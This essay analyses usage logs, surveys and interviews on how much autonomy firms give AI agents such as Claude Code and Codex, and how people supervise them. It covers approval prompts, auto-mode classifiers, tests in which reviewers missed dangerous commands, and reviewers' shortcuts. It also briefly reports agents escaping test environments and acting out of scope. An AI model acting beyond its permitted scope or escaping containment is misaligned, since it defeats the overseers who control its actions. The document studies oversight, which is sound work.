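Users are also writing down more of their supervision in advance. Codex lets them save instructions for a recurring job, such as a team's rules for drawing charts or the steps in a regular report, as a *skill*. The share of weekly users who invoked at least one skill rose from 5.4% in early March to 26.6% in mid-June. Some skills are ready-made features, such as image generation, but part of the growth came from skills that users wrote themselves. Users who write out a procedure tell the agent how to do the job as well as what to achieve, which is close to the opposite of giving it an open-ended goal. Anthropic's office shop improved when its designers did something similar. Writing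 out the procedure may also let people leave the agent alone for longer, because they don't have to explain the steps each time.

### How long Claude Code works before it stops

The best source on run length is Anthropic's February 2026 study of autonomy. It measures the *turn*, the time from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable.

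Only the longest turns got longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. One turn in 1,000 is that long, so at four turns per session, which Anthropic elsewhere gives as typical, a user would see one about every 250 sessions.

Anthropic considers the longest turns the best sign of where autonomy is heading. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which links Claude Code records to data on programmers' output, also concentrates on the top percentile of turns, though its dataset is private as well. Focusing on these turns makes some sense because millions of new users with small requests can hide what experienced users are doing. But changes in who uses the product can also easily affect the longest turns, which became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this happened because the number of users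 had doubled by mid-February and because people had returned from the holidays to more tightly defined work. If the second explanation is right, some of the longest runs came from hobby projects, where people faced no competitive pressure to drop checks and a bad result did little harm.

Run length also depends on the model's speed. Anthropic sells a fast mode that generates text 2.5 times as quickly. In that mode, a 45-minute turn could take as little as 18 minutes with the same work done and the same supervision.

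### From approving each action to watching and interrupting

By default, Claude Code users approve each action, but they can choose to approve everything automatically. According to Anthropic, people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of their sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times.

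Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. In its view, new users check each step in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. We would expect this shift from approving to monitoring if supervised automation stays competitive. The interpretation is plausible for many users, but an interruption rate is a poor measure of how closely people are watching.

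An interruption shows that the user was paying attention at that moment. In the 91% of turns that experienced users didn't interrupt, they may have been reading along or may not have been watching. A turn without approvals may also contain more actions, and so more chances to interrupt. If experienced users' turns contained twice as many actions as newcomers' turns, experienced users would interrupt slightly less often per action, even though they interrupted 9% of turns and newcomers 5%. Users also interrupt for reasons other than correcting Claude. They supplied missing technical context or corrected it in 32% of cases, stopped it because it was slow, had hung or was doing too much in 17%, and already had enough help to continue alone in 7%.

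The most experienced users are also an unusual group. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who were unhappy with the agent would have left before then. The rise in automatic approval therefore reflects growing trust, but also doubters leaving and some people changing a default they never liked. Even these experienced users kept at least some approvals in more than half of their sessions.

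Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped itself more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of these stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for confirmation before acting. Supervising an agent that asks at the right moments takes much less effort than approving every step. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, but acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop when it should.

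### Human involvement in agents that other firms build

Many firms build agents on Anthropic's models through its API, which lets other software use the models. Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 individual actions by these agents. About 80% of the actions came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as limited permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending a customer an email.

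The 73% could be too high or too low. Anthropic checked the classifications by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it identified no human involvement, but sometimes identified involvement where there was none. For example, an agent that moderates users' messages reads a lot of human writing that isn't meant to direct it. Anthropic therefore treats its figures on involvement as upper bounds. But customers may review the agent's work later in their own systems, where Anthropic can't see it.

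The 0.8% is less reassuring than it sounds because it is a share of actions, and the share of jobs that include an irreversible action could be much higher. If an agent takes 125 actions to answer each complaint and only the last one, an email to the customer, is irreversible, then 0.8% of its actions are irreversible but every job includes one. The sample also gives more weight to jobs with many steps, so an agent that edits 200 files counts 200 times as much as an agent that makes one payment. The two percentages alone don't show whether a person was involved in the irreversible actions, where approval beforehand is most useful.

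A person seemed to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest goals, such as editing a line of code, compared with 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic says this is probably because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, and because complex work may come disproportionately from experienced users. Both reasons support the idea that demand for longer tasks brings fewer checks on individual actions, though a firm could in principle have one without the other.

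The same study has some evidence on the kinds of goals that autonomous agents pursue. Claude rated groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Several of the most autonomous groups were narrow standing jobs. Agents that checked the health of a computer system scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, and agents that sent meeting reminders scored 7.6 and 1.7. These resemble the payables agent, which pays bills on its own but has no wider aim. The closest thing to an open-ended goal was a group of agents that traded cryptocurrency for profit, which scored 7.7 for autonomy, though Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real. So firms do give agents standing jobs with little supervision. But the published examples are only the extremes, so they don't show how common open-ended goals are.

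### Who decides what to do

Anthropic's June 2026 study of expertise measured who made the decisions in a session, rather than who approved the actions. The sessions came from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. By this count, users made about 70% of the planning decisions but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

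Each prompt led to about ten actions on average. The average was about eight when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. So even users who left most of the planning to Claude gave another instruction fairly soon.

This division of labour is the best evidence from usage records that people give agents bounded tasks. But if Claude offers three approaches and the user picks the first, the study presumably credits the user with the decision, even though Claude chose the options. This may happen often, since offering a choice is the most common reason for Claude to stop. Gwern's worry about tools applies here, because a person who relies on the machine's summary of the options may keep the decision in name only. The study also gives equal weight to trivial and important decisions.

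Experts probably get longer runs than novices mainly because they bring larger or different work, and only partly because they direct the agent better. Experts got about 12 actions per prompt, roughly 140% more than novices, who got about five. After Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each of the four steps from novice to expert was associated with about 9% more actions, which compounds to about 41% more for an expert.

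Users with more expertise also tended to get better results. About 15% of sessions by apparent novices ended in success with clear evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions by users rated intermediate or above. Language models rated both the users and the results from the same transcripts, so a session that went smoothly may have made its user look more competent. If expertise does improve results, firms have a commercial reason, separate from safety, to have someone who knows the subject direct the agent.

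### Testing the "deployment overhang"

Anthropic uses data on run length and interventions to support its claim of a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than users give them. If so, competition could increase autonomy quickly, even without better models.

One of Anthropic's reasons for thinking the model could have handled longer runs is that the longest turns grew smoothly. If run length depended only on what the model could do, it should have jumped with each new release. Smooth growth therefore suggests that something else mattered, such as users' trust or improvements to the product. The later shortening of the longest turns also suggests this, since the models had presumably not become worse. But run length could depend on these other things even if the model couldn't have handled longer runs.

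The other reason concerns Anthropic's own staff, whose interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while its success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled. In economic models, people intervene less as an agent becomes more reliable. These changes would be evidence of an overhang only if the staff had cut their interventions by less than the improvement justified, which the two figures can't establish. The success rate also covers only the most difficult tasks, while the intervention figure covers sessions in general.

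Anthropic also compares the longest turns with Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon of nearly five hours, but warns that the two aren't directly comparable. If an agent works seven times as fast as a person, it finishes a task that takes a person five hours in about 43 minutes, roughly the length of those turns. In that case, the most ambitious users might already be giving the model tasks about as long as its 50% horizon.

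If most users do stay well below that limit, they may be right to. In the earlier calculation, an agent with an even chance of completing 693 steps without an error was cheapest to run with a check every 95 steps. By Anthropic's reasoning, an owner who checked that often would appear to be leaving most of the agent's autonomy unused, but checking less often would cost the owner more.

Anthropic's data come from users who chose their own settings, so the cautious users may have had good reasons for their caution. A company with access to the logs could test for the overhang better by turning on automatic approval for a random half of willing users, then comparing how much work each half finished and how much of it they later had to undo. If the users with automatic approval finished more work and undid no more of it, the overhang would be real for buyers, who could get more done by supervising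 less.

### The same model in different products

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its models, provides somewhat better evidence. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic used a classifier to rate Claude's autonomy in each conversation from 1 to 5. Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code than in ordinary chat or Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, for 26 of the 31 kinds of output shown. The average difference was 0.37 points. About two-thirds of it arose because people delegated more of the same tasks in Claude Code, and the rest because they used it for different things.

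Blog posts are the clearest example. The requests were similar, but the median conversation that produced a post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, compared with a single prompt in Claude Code.

Claude Code sessions had 0.26 points more autonomy even among conversations that all ran on Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-range model, so the gap isn't only due to people using the most capable models far more in Claude Code. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. This supports part of the overhang claim, because people gave the same model more latitude in one product than in another. It doesn't show that they were right to do so, because the comparison doesn't measure quality, and a post that took 13 rounds may be a better post. People also choose the product to suit their purpose, and someone who opens a coding agent to write an article has probably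 already decided to delegate.

If the product shapes behaviour this much, the amount of autonomy in use depends partly on what sellers build and which defaults they set. A firm that buys Claude Code to fix bugs may also come to supervise other work less, without ever comparing a supervised version with an unsupervised one.

People seem to put more effort into directing AI when the work is more valuable, even though the AI also produces more per turn. Anthropic matched work conversations in chat and Cowork to occupations and compared the best-paid third with the worst-paid third. In the best-paid third, Claude produced 1.34 times as much output per turn, and users took 1.53 times as many turns.

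### Automation and augmentation over time

The Economic Index also tracks how people's use of Claude changes over time. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *automation*, where the user mainly wants a task completed, from *augmentation*, where the user learns, refines work with Claude or asks for feedback. The most hands-off form of automation is *directive* use, in which the user assigns a task and Claude completes it with little further exchange. The shares of these types of use on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, changed as follows.

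| Data from | Automation | Augmentation | Directive use (part of automation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 56% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | 32% |

In August 2025 people seemed to be steadily delegating more, and automation exceeded augmentation for the first time. Directive use then fell to 32% in November, whereas the earlier trend would have put it at about 44%. Anthropic (2026) suggests that new features, such as file creation and memory that lasts between conversations, may have encouraged people to work with Claude more closely. It still thinks the underlying trend is towards automation, because the November figure was higher than January's.

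That difference is only four points, and the measurement may not be precise enough to support a trend. When Appel and colleagues used an older Claude model to classify the August conversations, they got 45% automation instead of 49%, so changing the classifier can shift the result by as much as the whole rise from January to November. They still found a significant increase in directive use up to August with the older classifier, so that part of the change seems real.

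Anthropic (2026) examined conversations from February 2026 and found that augmentation on Claude.ai had risen slightly again. Meanwhile, some coding was moving from Claude.ai to the API, where work tends to be more automated. If the people who delegate most leave Claude.ai, average delegation there will fall even if nobody changes their habits. This can't fully explain the rise in augmentation, since the shift back to it in November occurred across many kinds of work.

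Automation accounted for 77% of business use of the API in August 2025. This is compatible with the finding that a person was involved in 73% of agents' actions. If a clerk tells an agent to reconcile a bank statement and reads the result, her request counts as automation even though she was involved from start to finish. The automation share therefore measures how much conversation a job takes and is a poor measure of supervision. The share had fallen sharply by February 2026, perhaps because Claude Code sessions had come to make up a large part of API traffic.

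Anthropic found that people who had signed up for Claude.ai at least six months earlier delegated to it less than newer users did and more often refined their work with it. Their conversations were also about four percentage points more likely to succeed, after adjustment for the task, model, country and other factors. In Claude Code, experienced users approve fewer actions before Claude takes them. Both findings would make sense if experience teaches people to stop approving routine steps and put more effort into steering the work. Selection may also explain both, because people don't keep using a product for six months if it works badly for them.

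### Work with no user present

Most of these figures on supervision describe sessions with a person at the keyboard. Both of Anthropic's studies of Claude Code use only interactive sessions, and the Codex figures on running time leave out agents started by a batch script. Such an agent might test a program every night or read each morning's invoices before anyone arrives. Anthropic says non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity and that it doesn't yet have a framework for measuring it.

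This gap matters more than most because it probably covers the least supervised work. It can also make supervision appear to rise when it is falling. Suppose a firm's programmers run 1,000 agent sessions a week, approving every action in 600 of them and none in the other 400. If the firm turns those 400 into overnight scripts, the usage records will cover only the remaining 600, so its programmers will appear to approve every action. In fact the firm supervises less than before, since nobody is there to interrupt the overnight runs.

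Anthropic reports that two kinds of automated workflow at least doubled their share of its API traffic between November 2025 and February 2026. One was sales outreach, including researching potential customers and drafting emails to them. The other was market trading, including monitoring positions, proposing investments and keeping traders informed. Much of the output is drafts and proposals that a person could still review, but Anthropic sees only the calls to its model and often can't see what happens to the output afterwards.

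Researchers can at least check the companies' account of interactive work against independent records. SWE-chat, which Baumann and co-authors published in 2026, is a public dataset of real sessions between open-source programmers and coding agents. According to Johnston and colleagues' summary, its main findings are that people use coding agents in very varied ways and correct them a good deal, and that real sessions often look unlike benchmark tests. Corrections are better evidence of supervision than approvals, because a user can approve an action without reading it but has to notice something wrong to correct it. Open-source programmers may be more careful than most, however. They too were present while the agent worked, so researchers still have to ask firms how they supervise the agents that run overnight.

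## Surveys and interviews with organisations that deploy agents

Surveys and interviews can show why a firm limits its agents, which usage logs rarely do. But the answers are less exact than logs, and many of the surveys come from companies that sell agents or the software to control them.

### What firms were running in 2025

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues give the most detailed account in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). Between April and November 2025, they interviewed the teams behind 20 agents and collected 306 survey responses, nearly all from people who had helped build at least one agent. Of the responses, 86 were about deployed agents, meaning agents in full use or in a pilot with real users.

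Most deployed agents worked within tight limits. About 68% could take at most ten steps before they needed input from a user, and 47% at most four. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, the agent followed a workflow its builders had defined in advance. An insurance agent, for example, looked up a patient's coverage, reviewed whether the treatment was medically necessary, and then identified risks. It did each task on its own, but its builders had fixed the sequence and the objective. Some of these sequences were long, with more than 20 subtasks, so a firm can automate longer work without giving an agent an open-ended goal. Only one team let its agent explore freely. That agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, and its changes had to pass software tests before they went further.

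People directly used 92.5% of the deployed agents, and just over half of the agents served the firm's own employees. Some of these systems are closer to tool AI than to agents. Six of the interviewed teams gave their systems read-only access to data. One such system investigates faults in computer services and proposes a fix, which an engineer then applies or rejects.

The 68% comes from 60 answers, so its margin of error would be about 12 percentage points even if the sample were random. The question was also ambiguous. Pan and colleagues asked how many steps or cycles could run until the agent required user input, so an agent that answers a question in six steps and waits for the next question would get the same answer as one that stops after six steps for approval. Some of the short runs may therefore reflect small jobs rather than close supervision. Claude Code's average was similar,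 at about ten actions per instruction, and many of those runs presumably ended because the job was done.

Pan and colleagues found their respondents at events in Berkeley, at a meetup for agent builders, through professional networks and on social media, so the respondents probably know more about agents than the average firm does. The study focuses on deployed agents and leaves out failed ones, so it can't show whether the deployed agents' limits helped them succeed. When Pan and colleagues included prototypes and research systems, the agents could typically run for more steps. They interpret this as builders tightening the limits before release. But they compared different systems at one point in time, and some of the prototypes may be more ambitious designs that will reach customers later.

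Only 39% of builders had compared their agent with a non-agentic alternative, which was either existing software or people doing the work by hand. Of those, 83% would choose the agent, though they were judging systems they had helped build. This supports Gwern's claim that buyers want more than advice, but nobody asked these builders to choose between supervised and unsupervised agents.

### Why builders limit their agents

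Builders mostly wanted agents to save labour. Of those who gave reasons, 73% wanted work done faster or more efficiently, 64% wanted to use fewer human hours, and 50% wanted to automate routine work. Firms with these aims would also like to spend fewer hours on review, so something must be preventing them from cutting it.

The main obstacle was reliability. When 29 builders ranked their challenges, 38% put technical performance (which includes reliability) first and 3% put governance first. In the interviews, teams described three recurring problems. They often couldn't tell whether an output was correct without asking an expert. Errors became more common as tasks became more complex. Older software, with its own security and compliance rules, restricted what the agent could do.

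Coding agents were an exception, because developers can check whether a program compiles and passes its tests. The insurance agent's mistakes might emerge only when a patient's approval came late or the insurer lost money. Both cases fit Catalini and colleagues' account of verification costs.

Speed mattered less than one would expect from Gwern's argument about human bottlenecks. Two-thirds of builders could accept a response time of minutes or longer. One team said that an agent taking five minutes was still more than ten times as fast as giving the job to a colleague. If the old process took days, an hour's wait for approval matters little. Voice agents were an exception, because callers notice a pause of a few seconds. For most of the other systems, wages are probably a stronger reason than delay to remove people.

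To save wages without giving up human review, some teams had already begun using a second language model to score each output. They sent outputs with low confidence scores to experts and had people check a random sample of the rest. This costs much less than checking everything, but a mistake with a high confidence score gets through unless it is in the sample.

### How developers check an agent's work

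A firm may require human review without knowing how well its staff do it. In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Twelve of the developers and all three authors worked for Microsoft, which sells coding agents. The sample is too small and too concentrated in one company to show how common any practice is, but the interviews describe the work of checking in more detail than a large survey could.

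Much of the supervision happened before the agent started work. Developers wrote standing instructions and listed actions the agent must never take, such as deleting certain files. They then drafted a plan with the agent and divided the job into pieces small enough to test. Afterwards they reviewed the code, which was the check they talked about most.

The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues studied rarely watched the agent while it worked. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's interpretation of its logs, in which experienced users move from approving actions to monitoring them. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the developers assigned such small tasks that the agent finished before monitoring was worthwhile. Some noticed trouble only from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Correcting the agent midway could also fail, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the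 prompt and start again. An interruption in a usage log may therefore come from someone who had barely been watching.

Developers reviewed an agent's work more closely when a mistake would do more harm. One approved every line of code for a large system, because colleagues would make decisions that relied on knowing exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let the agent "just run wild" on a throwaway demonstration. A firm that weighed the cost of checking against the likely loss from mistakes would do much the same.

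Review was also tiring. Developers found an agent's code harder to understand than their own, and when they asked for a correction they had to review everything again, since the agent might have changed something else. They coped by taking shortcuts:

- They treated the agreed plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done.
- They accepted code because it passed its tests, some of which an agent had written.
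- They skimmed summaries and code for anything that looked wrong.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

The last shortcut is the most worrying, because the check is weakest where the developer is least able to notice a problem. One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Their employer could truthfully report that a person had approved the whole change. Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, which offers little protection if both agents tend to miss the same problems.

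These interviews took place more than a year ago and were about small tasks. Reviewing a day's work from a newer agent would take longer, so the shortcuts have probably become more tempting. One developer proposed that people should check only the specification and the tests, and treat the code as a black box. People would still supervise the work, but its quality would depend on whether the tests covered everything that mattered.

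### Plans to drop human approval

The technology news site VentureBeat has repeatedly asked firms whether they let changes reach their live systems without a person's approval. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 56% of respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents already allowed some changes on the basis of automated tests alone, or were preparing to within a year, compared with 75% in July. The August survey had 140 respondents, and the July survey had 108 according to Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake* (2026).

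The August answers look less dramatic once plans and current practice are separate.

| Changes without human review, August 2026 | All 140 respondents | Those with autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|
| Already allow some | 27% | 32% |
| Preparing to allow some within a year | 20% | 24% |
| Rule it out for the foreseeable future | 35% | 42% |
| Unsure | 2% | 2% |
| Have no autonomous agents | 16% | – |

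Of the firms with agents, 32% had dropped human review, but only for particular low-risk agents or changes. The 56% figure also includes firms that planned to do so but had not yet.

The share of agent users that expected to keep human approval rose from 20% in July to 42% in August. In random samples of this size, chance would rarely produce such a large change. But VentureBeat's respondents chose to take part, and each survey had a different group. Final purchasing decision-makers made up 44% of the July group and 53% of the August group. Plumb notes that the share allowing or planning unreviewed changes also fell among these decision-makers, from 88% to 61%, so their larger share in August can't explain the whole drop.

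The groups also seem to have differed in other ways, since the share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% over the same month. Firms seldom adopt software that quickly, so part of both changes probably comes from who happened to answer. In June, according to Machine Learning Times, two-thirds allowed unreviewed changes or were working towards allowing them. That share may cover all respondents, in which case the comparable figure for August is 47%. Three monthly readings that rise and then fall are too few to establish a trend.

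Respondents to the August survey answered after agents had escaped from test environments that summer, which may have made some firms more cautious, though the survey can't show that it did. Of the firms that test agents before release, 61% had also seen at least one of their own pass its tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year.

According to Renascence's summary of the July survey, firms that had experienced such failures were moving faster towards removing people from release decisions. If supervised automation stays competitive, we would expect the failures to make firms cut an agent's permissions instead. The most likely explanation for the faster move is that firms with many agents have both more chances to fail and more wages to save. Even so, a customer-facing failure evidently didn't deter most of the firms that had one. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents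 Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another common kind of failure, but acting out of scope could mean anything from opening the wrong file to something much worse, so the 65% is poor evidence that agents pursue unassigned goals.

Small changes in a question can greatly change how much trust a survey appears to show. Caylent's *98% of Enterprise Leaders Would Let AI Agents Run Production* (2026), published in the same month as VentureBeat's 56%, announced a survey of 200 leaders at large North American firms. In it, 98% said they would let agents make changes to live systems under some conditions. Those conditions could include a person approving each change, and Caylent's technology chief recommends letting people approve agents' actions quickly. Caylent sells help with these systems, and all of its respondents were already working with agents or considering them.

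In an earlier survey, from July 2025, 603 business and technology leaders were far more cautious when asked whether they trusted agents with core business processes (Fortune, 2025). Only 6% fully trusted agents with such processes, 43% trusted them only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% kept them to supervised or non-core work. An automation company and Amazon's cloud business sponsored the survey, so the cautious results ran against the sponsors' commercial interests.

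### Stated policy and actual use

Surveys and usage records sometimes seem to contradict each other because they measure different decisions. Experienced Claude Code users often let the agent act without approvals, while 42% of the agent users VentureBeat surveyed expected to keep human approval for changes to live systems. A programmer can let the agent edit files freely and still ask a colleague to approve the release. TechRadar's *How far can AI coding agents go independently?*, by an executive at the software company Gearset, cites Gearset research that fits this pattern, in which trust in AI was 82% when people were building software but 58% when they were releasing it.

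A more serious problem is that firms promise to review everything but may not have the time. Programmers who use AI submit many more changes, and few firms are likely to have increased their reviewing hours to match. In research by the software company Sonar, also cited in the TechRadar article, 38% of developers said AI-generated code took more effort to review than a colleague's. Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews show how a firm can formally keep a policy of full review while its developers read the plan or the test results instead of the code.

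Managers may also have little idea how much checking goes on. ITPro's *Half of agentic AI projects are still stuck at the pilot stage* covers a survey of 919 senior leaders by Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software. The leaders said that people verify 69% of agents' decisions. This is close to Anthropic's estimate of human involvement in agents' actions, but few executives can have counted, and neither figure distinguishes a careful check from a glance. Dynatrace also reported that only 13% of organisations relied entirely on fully autonomous agents, while 64% used a mixture of autonomous and supervised ones. That answer seems more reliable, since a manager is more likely to know which kinds of agent the firm has than how often staff verify their decisions.

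### Adoption, profit and workers' wishes

Large firms are adopting agents quickly. *The state of AI in 2026*, published by the consultancy McKinsey in August, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on profit stayed flat at 37%.

The second figure might have risen with the first if agents were already very profitable, but it wouldn't register a firm whose gain grew from small to large, since that firm counts the same in both years. The profit question also seems to concern AI in general, and new systems may take more than a year to pay for themselves. The two figures therefore don't show whether agents will eventually pay off. They do suggest that many firms are expanding their use of agents before profits clearly justify it, so expectations and fear of falling behind, rather than the results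 that economic selection depends on, may be driving some of the adoption.

A firm can also count as scaling agents when it uses them in one department under close supervision. Help Net Security's *Most agentic AI projects in production have stalled over data problems* (2026) reports much slower growth on a different measure. In a survey of 4,625 IT leaders in 14 countries, the share with agents in production rose from 29% to 32% in a year. Confluent, which ran the survey, sells data software and so has a commercial interest in emphasising data problems.

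The TechRadar article mentions research by Salesforce, another seller of agents, in which teams that saw a quicker return had given the agent a narrow scope and decided in advance when it should pass work to a person. This is almost the only survey evidence that links bounded tasks to profit. The link may only mean that well-run teams choose narrow tasks and would have made money anyway.

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao et al., 2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers about 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Workers favoured automating 46% of the tasks, most often because it would free their time for more valuable work. On a five-level scale of human involvement, from none to essential, an equal partnership between person and AI was the most common preference in 45% of occupations. For nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than AI experts considered necessary. Managers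 may or may not follow these preferences.

These answers are evidence that workers want help with routine, bounded tasks, but they are weaker evidence of what firms will buy. Workers may want to keep the tasks that earn them the highest wages, and employers would save the most by automating those tasks. The interviews also date from early 2025, when many of these workers had probably never used an agent.

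### Whether the limits will last

Pan and colleagues suggest that builders may deliberately keep humans involved even as models improve. Their evidence can't settle this, because they asked each builder only once, in 2025. When they asked what determined the number of steps, respondents could choose the complexity of the problem, the unpredictability of the agent or preset limits. They could not choose the law, liability or the customer's wishes, which are the reasons most likely to remain as models improve.

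Limits that exist only because agents make mistakes should loosen as agents improve, especially since builders want to save labour. But they may loosen slowly, because the best interval between checks grew much less than reliability did in the earlier calculation.

Difficulty in checking results is likely to last longer, because a firm has to know that a new model is better at the firm's own work. Three-quarters of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no set of test tasks with known answers and relied on user feedback, comparisons between live versions and monitoring. Frequent model releases could make checking harder. If an insurer needs six months to learn how an agent's decisions turned out, and it changes models every four, it will always be judging a model it no longer uses. Some of the evidence will carry over to the new model, but a cautious manager could reasonably keep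 the human reviewer.

Other obstacles have little to do with the model. In Confluent's survey, 66% of IT leaders named data infrastructure and quality as a problem, and 65% named governance, risk and compliance. Among organisations with agents in production, 77% had stalled projects because of these or related problems, including a lack of skills and doubts about the model's reliability. A better model won't correct an out-of-date supplier list, but firms can fix their data and governance problems, and a firm with clean data and narrow permissions has less reason to approve each of an agent's actions.

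The leaders in Dynatrace's survey expected people to keep a large role in the long term, with a 60–40 split between people and AI in business applications and an even split in IT and customer support. It's unclear what the split measures, and 60% of working hours would be very different from 60% of decisions. The Gearset executive expects agents to take on substantially more responsibility, with automatic checks doing much of the work that people do now, because no firm can have a person review every decision. Both expectations could be correct if people stop approving individual steps but still set the objective and accept the result.

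That seems the most likely outcome where mistakes take a long time to appear. In coding, where tests return results within minutes, organisations may also drop the final human review. Pan and colleagues could test this by returning to the 60 builders who answered the question about steps and asking which limits they lifted after switching to a better model.

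## What AI developers sell and how they use agents themselves

Product features supplement surveys of what buyers say they want from agents by showing what sellers expect buyers to pay for. A feature is weaker evidence of demand than a purchase, because a developer can add a setting with little work and wait to see who turns it on. AI developers are also among the heaviest users of their own agents, and they may want different things from agents than an accounts payable department does.

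### Longer runs and the limits sold with them

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 general-purpose agents, 24 of which came out or gained major agentic features in 2024 or 2025. By July 2026, Claude Code and Codex offered several ways to keep working without a person present. The table groups features that *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) lists or describes for the two products, though most of the limits work with more than one feature.

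| Feature | What it lets the agent do | Limits and checks in the same products |
|---|---|---|
| Goal modes | Plan, act, test and review repeatedly until it meets a condition | The stopping condition, which works best if software can measure it |
| Scheduled and background runs | Start at set times, or continue while the user does something else | Sandboxes, and saved checkpoints to return to |
| Parallel agents | Split a job among several agents | Separate working copies of the code, and screens for reviewing changes |
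| Automatic approval | Act without asking the user each time | A second AI system that reviews actions and can block them |

Osmani recommends goal modes for targets such as getting a web page to respond within a second, and warns against vague ones such as a better user experience. Used this way, a goal mode runs a bounded task, not an open-ended one, though it may take many attempts. He places most software engineering one level of autonomy lower, where a person hands over a defined task and stays nearby. In the most autonomous arrangement he describes, a manager agent takes jobs from a queue, assigns them to other agents and calls a person only when something goes wrong. People still define success and set the policies.

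### An automatic check in place of approvals

Claude Code used to need the user's approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Many users stopped reading the requests, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ways to avoid them. Users could run the agent in a sandbox, which is safe but needs configuring for each new capability, or turn off all the prompts, which is usually unsafe. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced a third option, auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action so that the user doesn't have to. At the time, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* still advised people to use it in isolated environments.

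On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, so earlier usage figures come from a product with a different default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) promotes auto mode as a way to leave a model working for hours, and also describes new limits. A classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The classifier should never approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside site.

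Anthropic justified the change partly by how people had used the old prompts. Users approved 97% of requests for single actions but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed. The high approval rate might only mean that most commands were harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. Testers became less careful during a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

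Adding human approval to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught in this test only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers caught just six that the classifier missed. But the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a programmer whose own database is at stake would probably do better. The seller also designed the test. Even if the figures are right, auto mode won't reduce harm if people use it to run far more actions. The testers let through nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as the classifier did, so if auto mode led users to run eight times as many actions of similar risk, about as much damage would get through as before.

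Auto mode increases supervision for some users. A quarter of interactive sessions had been starting with permission checks switched off, and the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were tempted to do the same. Other customers have people check the work at the end. The robotics company Nuro runs research agents overnight, and its engineers review the finished code changes in the morning. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. These arrangements fit the prediction that other checks will replace approvals if supervised automation stays competitive. However, the main replacement here is another AI system from the same developer, which might miss some of the same problems as the agent.

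### What the AI Agent Index documents

Anthropic publishes more about its safeguards than most sellers. Staufer and colleagues studied 30 products and searched public documentation on each for eight kinds of safety information, such as sandboxing, evaluations and outside testing. They found nothing in 135 of the 240 cases. They also rated each product's autonomy on Feng's scale, which runs from level 1, where the user directs every step, to level 5, where the user only observes.

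| Type of product | Number | Typical autonomy | Safety information missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat products with tools | 12 | Levels 1–3 | 44% |
| Browser agents | 5 | Levels 4–5 | 60% |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | Levels 1–2 during design, 3–5 once deployed | 66% |

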